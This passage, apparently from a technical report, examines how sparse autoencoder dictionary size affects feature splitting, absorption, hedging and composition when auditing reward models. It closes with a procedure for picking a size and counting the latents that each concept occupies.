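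The sparsity penalty causes this. When a specific concept never occurs without a general one, a single latent for the combination incurs a smaller penalty than a separate latent for each. The general latent can then stay off in these cases and fire only when the general concept occurs alone. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in such a hierarchy. They also trained a four-latent SAE on artificial data with four concepts. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one occurred only alongside another.

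The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger or sparser ones. Their measure probably undercounts, because it counts a case only when the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect. But spelling is an unusual test case, and the researchers did not measure absorption for the kinds of concepts that a reward model scores.

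In an audit, absorption could hide part of an effect and distort the rest. Suppose a reward model lowers an answer's score by 1.2 points for including a web address but adds 0.5 points for citing an encyclopedia. If Wikipedia links have their own latent and the general address latent doesn't activate on them, ablating the general latent doesn't change the score of an answer with a Wikipedia link. The Wikipedia latent shows a net effect of −0.7 points. An auditor could read this as a small penalty specific to Wikipedia, when the reward model scores Wikipedia links higher than links to other sites.

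### Stitching SAEs of different sizes

Splitting and absorption only rearrange information that the smaller SAE already had. Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs also capture information that smaller ones miss. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an older language model, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. Since an SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, they could add the contribution of a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one's output, which they call stitching. If this lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. The error rises when the smaller SAE already had that information, because the sum then counts it twice.

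Testing every combination would take too much compute, so the researchers sorted latents by decoder similarity. They call a latent of the larger SAE a "novel latent" if its cosine similarity to every latent of the smaller SAE is below 0.7, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise. They chose 0.7 after adding each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent SAE, one at a time. Latents below that threshold tended to lower the error, and those above it tended to raise it. For two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the threshold was 0.4, so an auditor would have to find the threshold for each reward model.

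Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) had no close match in the 768-latent SAE, and adding them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where the phrase occurred, the smaller SAE's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. If an SAE is missing a reward-relevant concept in this way, ranking and grouping its latents won't reveal it, because the concept affects the score through the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

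Adding a reconstruction latent makes sense only if its counterparts are removed. The researchers linked every pair of latents above the threshold and swapped each connected cluster as a whole. They moved gradually from the 768-latent SAE to one with 12,288 latents by alternating between adding novel latents and swapping clusters. Adding latents raised the number active at once, while swapping lowered it. They report that both steps reduced the error on average, although they write in their appendix that individual swaps generally increase it.

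Each latent also fires less often in a larger dictionary. From the smallest SAE to the largest, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, but the average number of latents active on a token rose only from about 35 to 44. The average latent therefore fired on 4.6% of tokens in the smallest SAE and 0.045% in the largest, about a hundred times less often. A ranking that averages a latent's effect over all answers will rank such rare latents lower, even if their effects are large when they fire.

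Leask and colleagues found that SAEs of the same size were much more alike, with 94% of latents having a match above 0.7. Only about 1% did in the much smaller TinyStories SAEs, so agreement between training runs appears to vary greatly with the setup.

### Composition and meta-SAEs

Some reconstruction latents were close to several latents of the smaller SAE at once. Splitting doesn't explain this, since a piece of one broad latent should resemble only that latent. Leask and colleagues use colored shapes to illustrate how else it could happen. A small SAE might have six latents, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, and use two of them for each picture. A larger SAE might instead have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one latent then has to fire for each picture, which lowers the sparsity penalty even if color and shape are independent. But "blue" no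 longer has its own latent and is represented only by three latents that each also represent a shape.

Composition can hide a concept from an auditor even when the combined latents fire often. Suppose including a web address lowers the reward by 1.2 points, thanking the user raises it by 1.0, and the effects add up. A latent for answers that do both would show a drop of only 0.2. The auditor would probably skip it and miss two large biases that nearly cancel out.

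To check whether real latents combine simpler ones, the researchers trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital "E". A latent for rugby broke down into units for sports, words starting with "R", Ireland, and sports leagues. The units for a latent about the Android operating system included a less obvious one, for Californian cities.

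These breakdowns were usually informative. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's directions also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with that SAE's closest matches made the meta-SAE's reconstructions only slightly worse. This supports the view that large SAEs partly recombine what small SAEs represent separately. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may contain information specific to Einstein in addition to the parts the meta-SAE found.

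Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides further). Stitching shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, and the meta-SAE results suggest that many latents in the larger ones are not atomic. Changing the dictionary size trades one problem for the other, and each size gives a different set of units. The results cover two language models and no very large SAEs, and the researchers remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task, but they give no rule for choosing. When they used the single best latent to predict known properties of text, such as the sentiment of a review, the relationship between size and accuracy varied between data sets.

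### How small dictionaries mix concepts

When a small SAE has no latent for a concept, it often mixes part of that concept into the latent for a related one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this "hedging" and attribute it to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

The simplest case has one latent and two perpendicular concepts, $g_1$ and $g_2$, each with strength 1. Suppose $g_2$ occurs in 20% of the cases where $g_1$ is present and never without it, and the latent fires at a fixed strength whenever $g_1$ is present. If the latent represents $g_1$ alone, the squared error is 0 in 80% of these cases and 1 in the other 20%, which averages 0.20. If it represents $g_1+0.2\,g_2$ instead, the error is $0.2^2=0.04$ in 80% of cases and $0.8^2=0.64$ in 20%, which averages 0.16. The mixture is less accurate when $g_1$ occurs alone but has a lower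 average error. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on data like these, the latent contained about a quarter as much of $g_2$ as of $g_1$.

Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. If the two concepts merely tend to occur together, the latent may mix them, although a strong sparsity penalty can prevent this. If they tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing concept, and a stronger penalty does not help.

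To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. They compared this with an identical SAE trained for just as long without new latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In a separate case study, they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and it came to represent links to CSS files, which control a web page's appearance. The old latent that changed the most along the new direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links. The "rel" latent had apparently represented part of the CSS concept until the new latent was added.

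Shrinking the dictionary to reduce absorption increases hedging, which also makes ablation less accurate. Suppose a small SAE has a latent for web addresses but none for computer code, and code appears in 20% of the answers with addresses. As in the calculation above, the address latent might also contain 0.2 of the code concept. If an address lowers the reward by 1.2 points and code raises it by 1.0, ablating the latent gives a penalty of only 1.0 for an address, even in answers without code.

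### Why the objective divides concepts

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that splitting and absorption follow from a general property of the loss. The theory covers an idealized SAE, in which the activations for each input can take whatever nonnegative values give the lowest loss. Dorrell derives a condition that latents must meet if no small change to them can lower the loss. For two latents that are each off on some inputs, it becomes

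$$-\cos\theta\in\Big[\min_{f_1=0}\frac{f_2-\mu_2}{\mu_2},\ \max_{f_1=0}\frac{f_2-\mu_2}{\mu_2}\Big],$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between their decoder directions, $\mu_2$ is the average activation of latent 2, and the minimum and maximum cover only inputs on which latent 1 is off. The fraction equals −1 when latent 2 is off too. The condition must also hold with the two latents exchanged.

Suppose latent 1 represents dogs, latent 2 represents labradors, and every labrador also activates the dog latent. Then the labrador latent is always off when the dog latent is off, so the interval shrinks to the single point −1. The condition now requires $\cos\theta=1$, so a dog latent and a labrador latent with different directions can't coexist at the optimum.

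Concepts that never occur together cause no such conflict. If latent 2 fires at a constant strength on a share $q$ of inputs and never together with latent 1, the interval runs from −1 to $(1-q)/q$. That upper limit is at least 1 when $q$ is at most one half, so any angle is allowed. Splitting dogs into separate breeds satisfies the condition, and so does absorption, which turns the dog latent into a latent for every dog except labradors. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one piece covers the leftover cases.

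Dorrell derives a similar condition for concepts the SAE leaves out. If a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the optimal dog latent must include some of the labrador direction. Chanin and colleagues found the same mixing in small SAEs.

The objective also gives no reason to stop dividing. Suppose two latents with unit directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ reconstruct an activation as $f_1d_1+f_2d_2$. By the triangle inequality,

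$$\|f_1d_1+f_2d_2\|\le f_1+f_2 .$$

The right side is the current penalty, and the left side is the penalty for one latent pointing straight at the result. With enough spare latents, the loss is therefore lowest when every activation has its own latent, except that activations in the same direction from the SAE's bias can share one and those very close to the bias need none. Such a dictionary would reconstruct the data very well but be useless to an auditor, so low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary divides concepts sensibly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) likewise warns that an SAE can do well on common evaluations while splitting one property of the network across several latents.

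Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on web text at one layer of GPT-2 Small, and none of about 14 million pairs of latents violated it. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the SAE to computer code, to French or German text, or to other layers. An auditor could use the same check to look for signs that an SAE trained on general text fits a reward model's answers poorly. The condition is necessary for an SAE to be optimal, but not sufficient.

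One set of experiments suggests that SAEs may stay far from the optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known concepts in 64 dimensions. In most of the settings, some concepts occurred only with a parent concept, so the theory predicts latents that merge the two. No SAE had a merged latent by the study's definition, and none recovered all 256 concepts. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with 10 to 28 times as much activity as the true concepts had. In most settings, the latent closest to a typical concept had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with that concept. Training longer or in smaller batches, as developers usually do, did not change the outcome.

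A larger dictionary helped more than any other change. Doubling it from 256 to 512 latents at the same settings raised the share of concepts with a close match from 0.1% to 3.6%. It also produced the only splits, in 5 of 20 runs. Plascencia used a basic type of SAE, and about eight concepts were active at once, more than in many similar experiments. The results don't rule out absorption in language models, where Chanin and colleagues observed it directly, but they show that an auditor can't assume a trained SAE will behave as the theory of optimal dictionaries predicts.

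### Concepts that vary continuously

The examples so far treat a concept as a single direction that is present or absent, but some concepts vary along a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied activations for years, weekdays, temperatures and colors in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The activations for weekdays lie roughly on a loop. A few latents could describe such a curve by acting as coordinates, but the SAEs they trained mostly used many latents that each covered part of it. Some of the latents for years represented the decade, and others fired on years with the same last digit. Many of the latents overlapped, and reconstructing a curve took far more of them than its number of dimensions would require.

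Such concepts could take up latents that would otherwise represent something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that dozens of latents could each cover a small arc, lowering the loss slightly each time. They then treated training as a problem of allocating $N$ latents. Concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, which leave a loss of $L(n_i)$, and training minimizes

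$$\sum_i p_i\,L(n_i)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i=N .$$

If each concept needs only one latent, a dictionary of $N$ latents does best by representing the $N$ most frequent concepts, and a larger dictionary adds rarer ones. With curved concepts, additional latents for a common concept can lower the loss more than a first latent for a rare one. Suppose a concept's frequency falls with its rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and its loss falls with its number of latents $n$ as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, ten times as many latents would cover only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single very common curved concept took up most of a dictionary, so 100 million latents covered only 3 million concepts.

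Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice, but their results give a reason to doubt it. On their circles and spheres, every point was the same distance from the center. When they also varied the distance, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Latents crowded along one curve should also have nearly parallel neighbors, but few latents in the Gemma-2-2B SAEs had them. The results for Llama show that SAEs use more latents than necessary for curved concepts, though the excess is much smaller than in the simulation. In a reward model, several latents might likewise split a graded property, such as an answer's length or degree of confidence, with each covering only part of the range.

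### How division changes an audit's ranking

An audit can miss the same concept in two ways. Suppose web addresses appear in 6% of answers and lower those answers' scores by 1.2 points. If one latent represents them, its mean effect over all answers is $0.06\times1.2=0.072$. An auditor who examines only latents with a mean effect of at least 0.03 will find it.

Suppose a larger SAE divides this latent into six exclusive children, such as latents for different kinds of sites. Each fires on 1% of answers and lowers their scores by 1.2 points. Or suppose it divides the latent into six co-firing parts, such as latents for "https" and for the "://" after it. Each fires on the full 6% of answers but lowers their scores by only 0.2 points. In both cases each latent has a mean effect of 0.012 points, so none reaches the cutoff.

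| How latents represent web addresses | Answers on which each fires | Cost when it fires | Mean effect of each | Separate ablations on one answer with an address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 6% | 1.2 | 0.072 | One effect of 1.2 |
| Six exclusive children | 1% | 1.2 | 0.012 | One effect of 1.2 |
| Six co-firing parts | 6% | 0.2 | 0.012 | Six effects of 0.2 |

The reward model penalizes web addresses equally in all three cases, and the mean effects add up to 0.072 each time. Even three equal latents would hide the penalty, because each would have a mean effect of 0.024, which is below the cutoff. With two, each would have 0.036 and stay above it. With absorption, the concept might stay on the list but look less important. If the general latent fires on two thirds of the addresses and two site-specific latents cover the rest equally, the general latent's mean effect is 0.048 and the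 other two have 0.012 each.

Ranking latents by their average effect when they fire would bring back the exclusive children, each with an effect of 1.2. It would not help with the co-firing parts, which would rank below every latent with an effect larger than 0.2. It would also make the ranking noisier, because the averages for rare latents would be computed from few answers. In a sample of 4,000 answers, a child that fires on 1% would fire on about 40, and a narrower one might fire on only a handful.

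The two cases also call for different ablations. An auditor who ablates all six co-firing parts together on one answer will see the full effect of 1.2 points. Ablating all the exclusive children together on one answer has the same effect as ablating the one that is active, so the auditor has to add up their effects over many answers to measure their combined importance. The figures for the co-firing parts assume that their effects are additive. If the reward model can still detect an address after losing one part, each separate ablation will change the reward by less than 0.2 points, and the parts will rank even lower.

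The sparsity penalty does not encourage an SAE to merge co-firing parts like the web-address latents in the 2024 study. These latents fire on neighboring tokens, and an SAE reconstructs each token separately, so merging them would not reduce the penalty.

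## Choosing a dictionary size for a reward model

Researchers have studied preference data and reward models with dictionaries of 16 to 98,304 latents. The range is wide partly because some SAEs take a summary of a whole answer as input, while others take activations from inside a network. Most of the evidence for one size over another comes from prediction tests, and a dictionary can predict well regardless of how it divides a concept.

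### A small dictionary for preference data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue for a very small dictionary. They study the comparisons that developers use to train reward models, rather than the models themselves. A general-purpose embedding model turns each answer into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and the SAE takes as input the difference between the two vectors in a pair. The SAE has 32 latents, and on average four are active per pair. A language model describes each latent, and a regression that controls for length estimates how much the latent changes an answer's chance of winning. In votes from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, a latent for refusing the user's request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points.

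This result describes the people who voted. A reward model trained on their votes may have learned to penalize refusals or may have learned a cruder rule. The method can suggest concepts for an audit, but the auditor still has to test whether they change the reward model's score.

To see how much the 32 latents capture, Movva and colleagues used them to predict the judges' choices. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of the cases. Across five data sets, the latents averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. The latents' improvement over guessing was, on average, 67% of the reward model's and 84% of that from a regression on the full embeddings.

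The dictionary's share of the reward model's improvement ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which the 2024 study also used to train its reward model. Even the full embeddings reached only about half of the reward model's improvement on those comparisons, so the small dictionary is not the main reason for the low figure. More latents would probably have closed less than a third of the gap between the dictionary and the reward model.

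Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 latents that predicted the judges' choices. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 (87%) were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The raters read finished descriptions of latents from a single dictionary size, so their ratings don't show whether another size would have been better.

In the appendix, Movva and colleagues compare dictionaries of 16, 32, 64 and 128 latents by counting the latents that had an accurate description and did not repeat another latent. The share of such latents fell from 39.3% at 32 to 29.2% at 128, which works out to an increase in number from about 13 to about 37. AUC did not improve. A separate comparison gives 18 of 32, so the absolute numbers may depend on the criteria. On one data set, where annotators compared answers written to reflect different values, the count rose from 24 to 72.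 The researchers consider the choice of size a judgment call and use 32 by default.

An auditor might reasonably prefer 128. If a concept appears in 1% of pairs, predicting those pairs perfectly instead of guessing raises overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. A measure like AUC would barely change, even though the concept could be the quirk that a language model learns to exploit. A person can also still read 128 descriptions.

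A small dictionary doesn't prevent splitting either. The appendix lists five latents from one dictionary and describes two of them as refusals of harmful requests, in slightly different words. Some duplication came from the type of SAE rather than its size. A standard latent can't have a negative activation, so the SAE needed one latent for "the first answer has more of this" and another for "the second answer has more of this". The researchers removed these duplicates by allowing activations of either sign, and an auditor who trains an SAE on differences between answers could do the same.

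A dictionary size of 32 does not transfer to an SAE that reads a reward model's activations token by token. That SAE has to represent everything from apostrophes to famous names, while the 32-latent SAE only has to represent how two answers to the same prompt tend to differ. Even for preference data, Movva and colleagues expect that more varied prompts may need more latents and longer answers may need more of them active at once.

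### A dictionary that computes the score

Zhang and colleagues used a much larger dictionary in their reward model, SARM. It has 16 times as many latents as the hidden state has entries, or 49,152 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 65,536 for an 8-billion-parameter one. They trained the SAE on general text, using only the activation at the last token of each sentence, because they wanted latents for the meaning of a passage rather than for individual words. They then froze the encoder and used about 80,000 preference pairs to train the layers below it and a linear head above it. Because the score is a weighted sum of latent activations, an auditor can calculate each latent's contribution (its activation times its weight in the head) without ablation or attribution patching, and can add these contributions to get the effect of a group. If six latents share a penalty for web addresses,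 their contributions add up to the whole penalty, provided the auditor has found all six.

Developers can also change the reward model by editing one weight. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled the weight of a safety latent, good answers to safety prompts scored higher and other scores hardly changed.

The sum shows how latents produce a score, but not what makes each latent fire. That still depends on half of a language model, which may combine several concepts in one latent. The approach also works only for reward models built this way, so an auditor can't use it to examine an existing one.

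The paper's examples suggest that a dictionary of this size divides concepts finely. Five of the latents with negative weights respond to offensive or illegal content, harmful advice, violence and crime, instructions for illegal acts, and the risks of getting caught. An auditor checking whether the reward model penalizes help with wrongdoing would probably want most of these in one group.

On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models score better answers above worse ones, the version of SARM built from the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 overall. The best conventional reward model of that size in the comparison scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, scored 72.3. SARM led in only one of the six categories, but its overall score shows that a reward model can use a readable sum without becoming less accurate. Two versions built from the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.5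 and 64.2.

The appendix reports tests of five dictionary sizes on the smaller model:

| Dictionary size relative to the hidden state | Latents | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 24,576 | 63.0 |
| 12 times | 36,864 | 62.6 |
| 16 times | 49,152 | 62.5 |
| 24 times | 73,728 | 63.9 |
| 32 times | 98,304 | 62.9 |

The scores show no trend across dictionary sizes, and the chosen size has the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues preferred it to larger sizes because it adds fewer parameters. The results for the largest dictionary may be a copying error, because they match those of a different experiment in the appendix almost digit for digit.

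Dictionary size may still matter in an audit despite these scores. If a larger dictionary splits a latent into several pieces, the linear head can give each piece the same weight, and the score stays the same. High accuracy also doesn't require meaningful latents. Replacing the larger model's trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the score only from 73.6 to 68.4.

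Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *SparseRM*, where they built small reward models from publicly available SAEs. They compared how often each latent fired on preferred and rejected answers, then picked the 128 latents with the widest margin in favor of each. They projected the language model's activation onto each latent's decoder direction and passed the 256 resulting numbers to a small network. Accuracy fell when they used fewer latents and hardly improved, or even fell, when they used more. But replacing the decoder directions with random ones lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points on the three test sets, so an auditor who chose a dictionary by its accuracy could end up with latents that are impossible to name.

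### Dictionary size and data cleaning

Shi and colleagues tested dictionary size by using latents to clean training data. They ranked their 16,384 latents by how differently each fired on chosen and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate the top ones for relevance to safety, and kept 32 with the highest rating. To score an answer, they added up the activations of the latents for safe behavior, subtracted those of the latents for unsafe behavior, and divided by the answer's length. A training pair's safety score was the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. They removed the pairs with the lowest safety scores, trained a new reward model on the rest, and measured its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

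Without cleaning, the 1-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.30%. The appendix gives these results for three dictionary sizes:

| Pairs removed | 8,192 latents | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.65% | 93.06% | 93.78% |
| 4% | 93.24% | 94.20% | 93.92% |
| 6% | 93.65% | 93.33% | 91.35% |
| 8% | 94.46% | 92.86% | 92.84% |
| 10% | 93.78% | 93.42% | 93.92% |

No dictionary size is best throughout. With 32,768 latents, accuracy drops by 2.57 points when the share of removed pairs rises from 4% to 6%, which is more than the largest gap between sizes in any row. Much of the variation may therefore be noise.

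The test also can't show which dictionary size would help an auditor recognize a concept. The safety score is a sum, so one latent for refusing help with fraud and another for refusing help with hacking can add up to the same score as a single latent for refusals. GPT-4o only had to judge whether each latent concerned safety, which is clear from either of the narrower latents, and nobody had to work out what the reward model was responding to.

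Dictionary size could still affect which latents reach GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues rank latents by the absolute value of

$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C},$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the latent's total activations on chosen and rejected answers, and $C$ is the average of $h_i^++h_i^-$ over all latents. Take a latent with totals of 30 and 10 in a dictionary where $C=40$. Its score is $20/80=0.25$. If a larger dictionary splits it into four equal pieces, each piece has totals of 7.5 and 2.5. If the average latent's total has also fallen to a quarter, $C$ is 10 and each piece still scores 0.25. But if the average total has only halved, $C$ is 20 and each piece scores 0.17. Concepts that split more than average therefore move down the list.

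### Nested dictionaries

An auditor can avoid committing to one size by training a dictionary that contains smaller ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, propose such a design and name it after Russian nesting dolls. They choose a series of sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_n$, the last of which is the full dictionary. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and so do the first $m_2$, and so on. In the notation used for ordinary SAEs, and leaving out an auxiliary term, the loss is

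$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big\|\,a-b-\sum_{i=1}^{m_k}f_i(a)\,d_i\Big\|^2 .$$

Nesting penalizes absorption. Suppose the first $m_1$ latents include one for web addresses, and a later latent represents Wikipedia links. Suppose also that a Wikipedia link contains two perpendicular directions, "address" and "Wikipedia", each with strength 1. In an ordinary SAE, the address latent can stay off for Wikipedia links if the Wikipedia latent represents both directions. In the nested SAE, the first $m_1$ latents must also reconstruct Wikipedia links on their own. Their squared error is 1 if the address latent fires and 2 if it does not, so training favors keeping it on.

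Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which some concepts occurred only with a parent concept. In the ordinary SAE, the parent's latent did not fire whenever a child's latent did. The nested SAE recovered the parents and children as separate latents. In a small language model for children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it. On Gemma-2-2B, nested SAEs had much less absorption and composition than ordinary ones with the same number of active latents. They reconstructed the activations slightly less well and took somewhat longer to train.

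The small inner dictionary has a drawback of its own. Like any small dictionary, it has a reason to hedge. In the earlier example, a lone latent for one concept also contained 0.2 of a second concept that appeared in 20% of the same cases. Suppose a nested SAE has this latent as its inner dictionary and adds a second latent for the missing concept. If the first latent contains a share $s$ of the second concept, the combined error is

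$$\underbrace{0.8\,s^2+0.2\,(1-s)^2}_{\text{first latent alone}}+\underbrace{0.8\,s^2}_{\text{both latents}},$$

which is lowest at $s=1/9$, or about 0.11. The outer dictionary roughly halves the mixing but does not remove it. For the web addresses and code discussed earlier, ablating the address latent would show a penalty of about 1.09 points, compared with 1.0 in the small ordinary SAE and a true penalty of 1.2.

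Auditors still have to choose the nested sizes. Movva and colleagues, who also train their SAE this way, use 8 and 32. The order of the latents shows which ones are meant to be general, but it does not show which earlier latent each later one belongs to. Nesting also does not make separate training runs produce the same latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that the most useful latents may not recur in another run or at another sparsity level.

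### Penalizing similar latents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, keep a single large dictionary and add a penalty to discourage splitting. The usual sparsity penalty looks at one input at a time, so it costs nothing to let different latents handle different cases of the same concept. C2R (short for cross-sample consistency regularization) looks at a whole batch of inputs. Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations over the batch, and let $j$ be the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of latent $i$. The penalty is the average over all latents of

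$$\max(0,\;d_i\cdot d_j)^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|+\|Z_j\|\big),$$

where the decoder directions have length one and $\|Z_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations.

Suppose a concept appears with strength 1 in 100 inputs of a batch. A single latent that fires on all of them has $\|Z\|=\sqrt{100}=10$. If two latents with the same direction each fire on 50, their norms add up to $2\sqrt{50}\approx14.1$. The ordinary sparsity penalty is 100 in both cases, so only the new penalty favors the single latent. Inputs here are tokens, so the penalty could also help merge latents that fire together on neighboring tokens, such as those for "https" and "://", if their directions are close. It would do almost nothing for the two repeated-text latents in the 2024 study, because their cosine similarity of 0.14 gives a weight of only 0.02.

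Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B and repeated each run with five random seeds. They added their penalty to a batch TopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a batch, and compared the result with a plain batch TopK SAE and a nested one. The table gives 95% confidence intervals where they matter to the comparison.

| SAE | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Fidelity of the model's output |
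|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.962 |
| Nested (Matryoshka) | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.960 |
| Batch TopK with C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.963 |

C2R cut absorption by about two thirds without making the reconstruction worse. The nested SAE cut it further, with slightly lower fidelity, and had less absorption than C2R in four of five further comparisons using other models, layers or training data. The evidence on splitting is weaker because the confidence intervals overlap and, on Qwen3-8B, a larger language model, all the SAEs needed the same number of latents per letter.

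Training can also lower the penalty without any merging, by turning two similar decoder directions away from each other. The average similarity between each latent and its closest neighbor dropped from 0.33 to 0.10, which could reflect fewer duplicates, directions that have moved apart, or both. An auditor who groups latents by direction might therefore find fewer pieces of a split concept in a C2R dictionary even if the concept is still split.

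Comparing every pair of 65,536 latents at each training step would take too much compute, so Jin and colleagues compare latents only within random blocks of 8,192, and only at every fifth step. This adds roughly 10% to the training time. Doubling their chosen penalty reduced absorption further but worsened reconstruction. They warn that the method may suppress separate concepts whose directions are similar. This matters for reward models because similar directions can have opposite effects on the score, and the penalty does not depend on the score.

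The benchmark closest to an audit tests whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. The nested SAE scored 0.117, C2R 0.105 and the plain SAE 0.035. The nested SAE and C2R both look promising for reward models, but the published comparisons all use language models.

### A procedure for choosing the size

No study has measured how the number of latents per concept changes with dictionary size in a reward model. An auditor can measure it for a few known concepts and use the results to choose a size for the rest of the audit.

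**The choice of dictionary size starts with the audit's questions.** Testing whether the reward model penalizes web addresses calls for a coarser dictionary than testing whether it treats encyclopedias differently from shops. Some audits don't need nameable latents. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) passes SAE activations to a classifier that detects when a small change of wording has reversed the reward model's preference. For this kind of audit, how the dictionary divides concepts probably matters less.

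The auditor should then list several concepts that are easy to add to or remove from an answer, such as a web address, an apology or repeated text. At least one should be rare and one should vary by degree, because a dictionary size that suits common on-off concepts may not suit others. For each concept, the auditor prepares pairs of answers that differ only in that concept and records how much the reward model's score changes. This measures the concept's full effect without depending on any SAE.

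With only two dictionary sizes, an auditor can see that a concept changed but not whether the trend continues, so it is better to train at least three. Sizes of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 would cover a wide range. If compute grows in proportion to the number of latents, the two smaller SAEs together add about 31% to the compute needed for the largest. Bussmann and colleagues say that training a range of sizes takes a lot of compute, but the amount may be manageable for a small reward model. Zhang and colleagues report that their SAE training took 40 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards.

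*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the same SAE trained twice on the same data may learn different concepts. The auditor should therefore train each dictionary size with at least two random seeds. If a concept is split across three latents in one run and seven in another at the same size, a difference of four latents between sizes is weak evidence that dictionary size had an effect.

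To isolate the effect of dictionary size, the auditor should train all the SAEs on the same activations from the same layer, with the same average number of active latents per token. TopK and batch TopK make it easy to match this average because the auditor sets it directly. With a sparsity penalty, the same penalty strength can give different averages at different dictionary sizes, so the auditor could mistake an effect of sparsity for an effect of size.

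The auditor should also count dead latents, which almost never fire, because a dictionary with many of them is effectively smaller than its nominal size. *Med-SegLens* (2026) compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times the size of the activation vector in a model that segments medical images. The largest had many more dead latents and more splitting, and the researchers chose the middle size.

**Count the latents that each known concept occupies.** For each size, the auditor uses attribution patching to find candidate latents on half of the prepared answers, then ablates them one at a time on the other half. Using separate halves keeps latents that stood out by chance from inflating the count. If $e_i$ is the average change in score from ablating latent $i$ on answers that contain the concept, the effective number of latents is

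$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i|e_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}.$$

Ecologists and economists use the same formula to count species or firms of unequal size. It gives 1 for a single latent and 6 for six latents with equal effects. If a general latent accounts for two thirds of the effect and two site-specific latents account for a sixth each, the formula gives 2.

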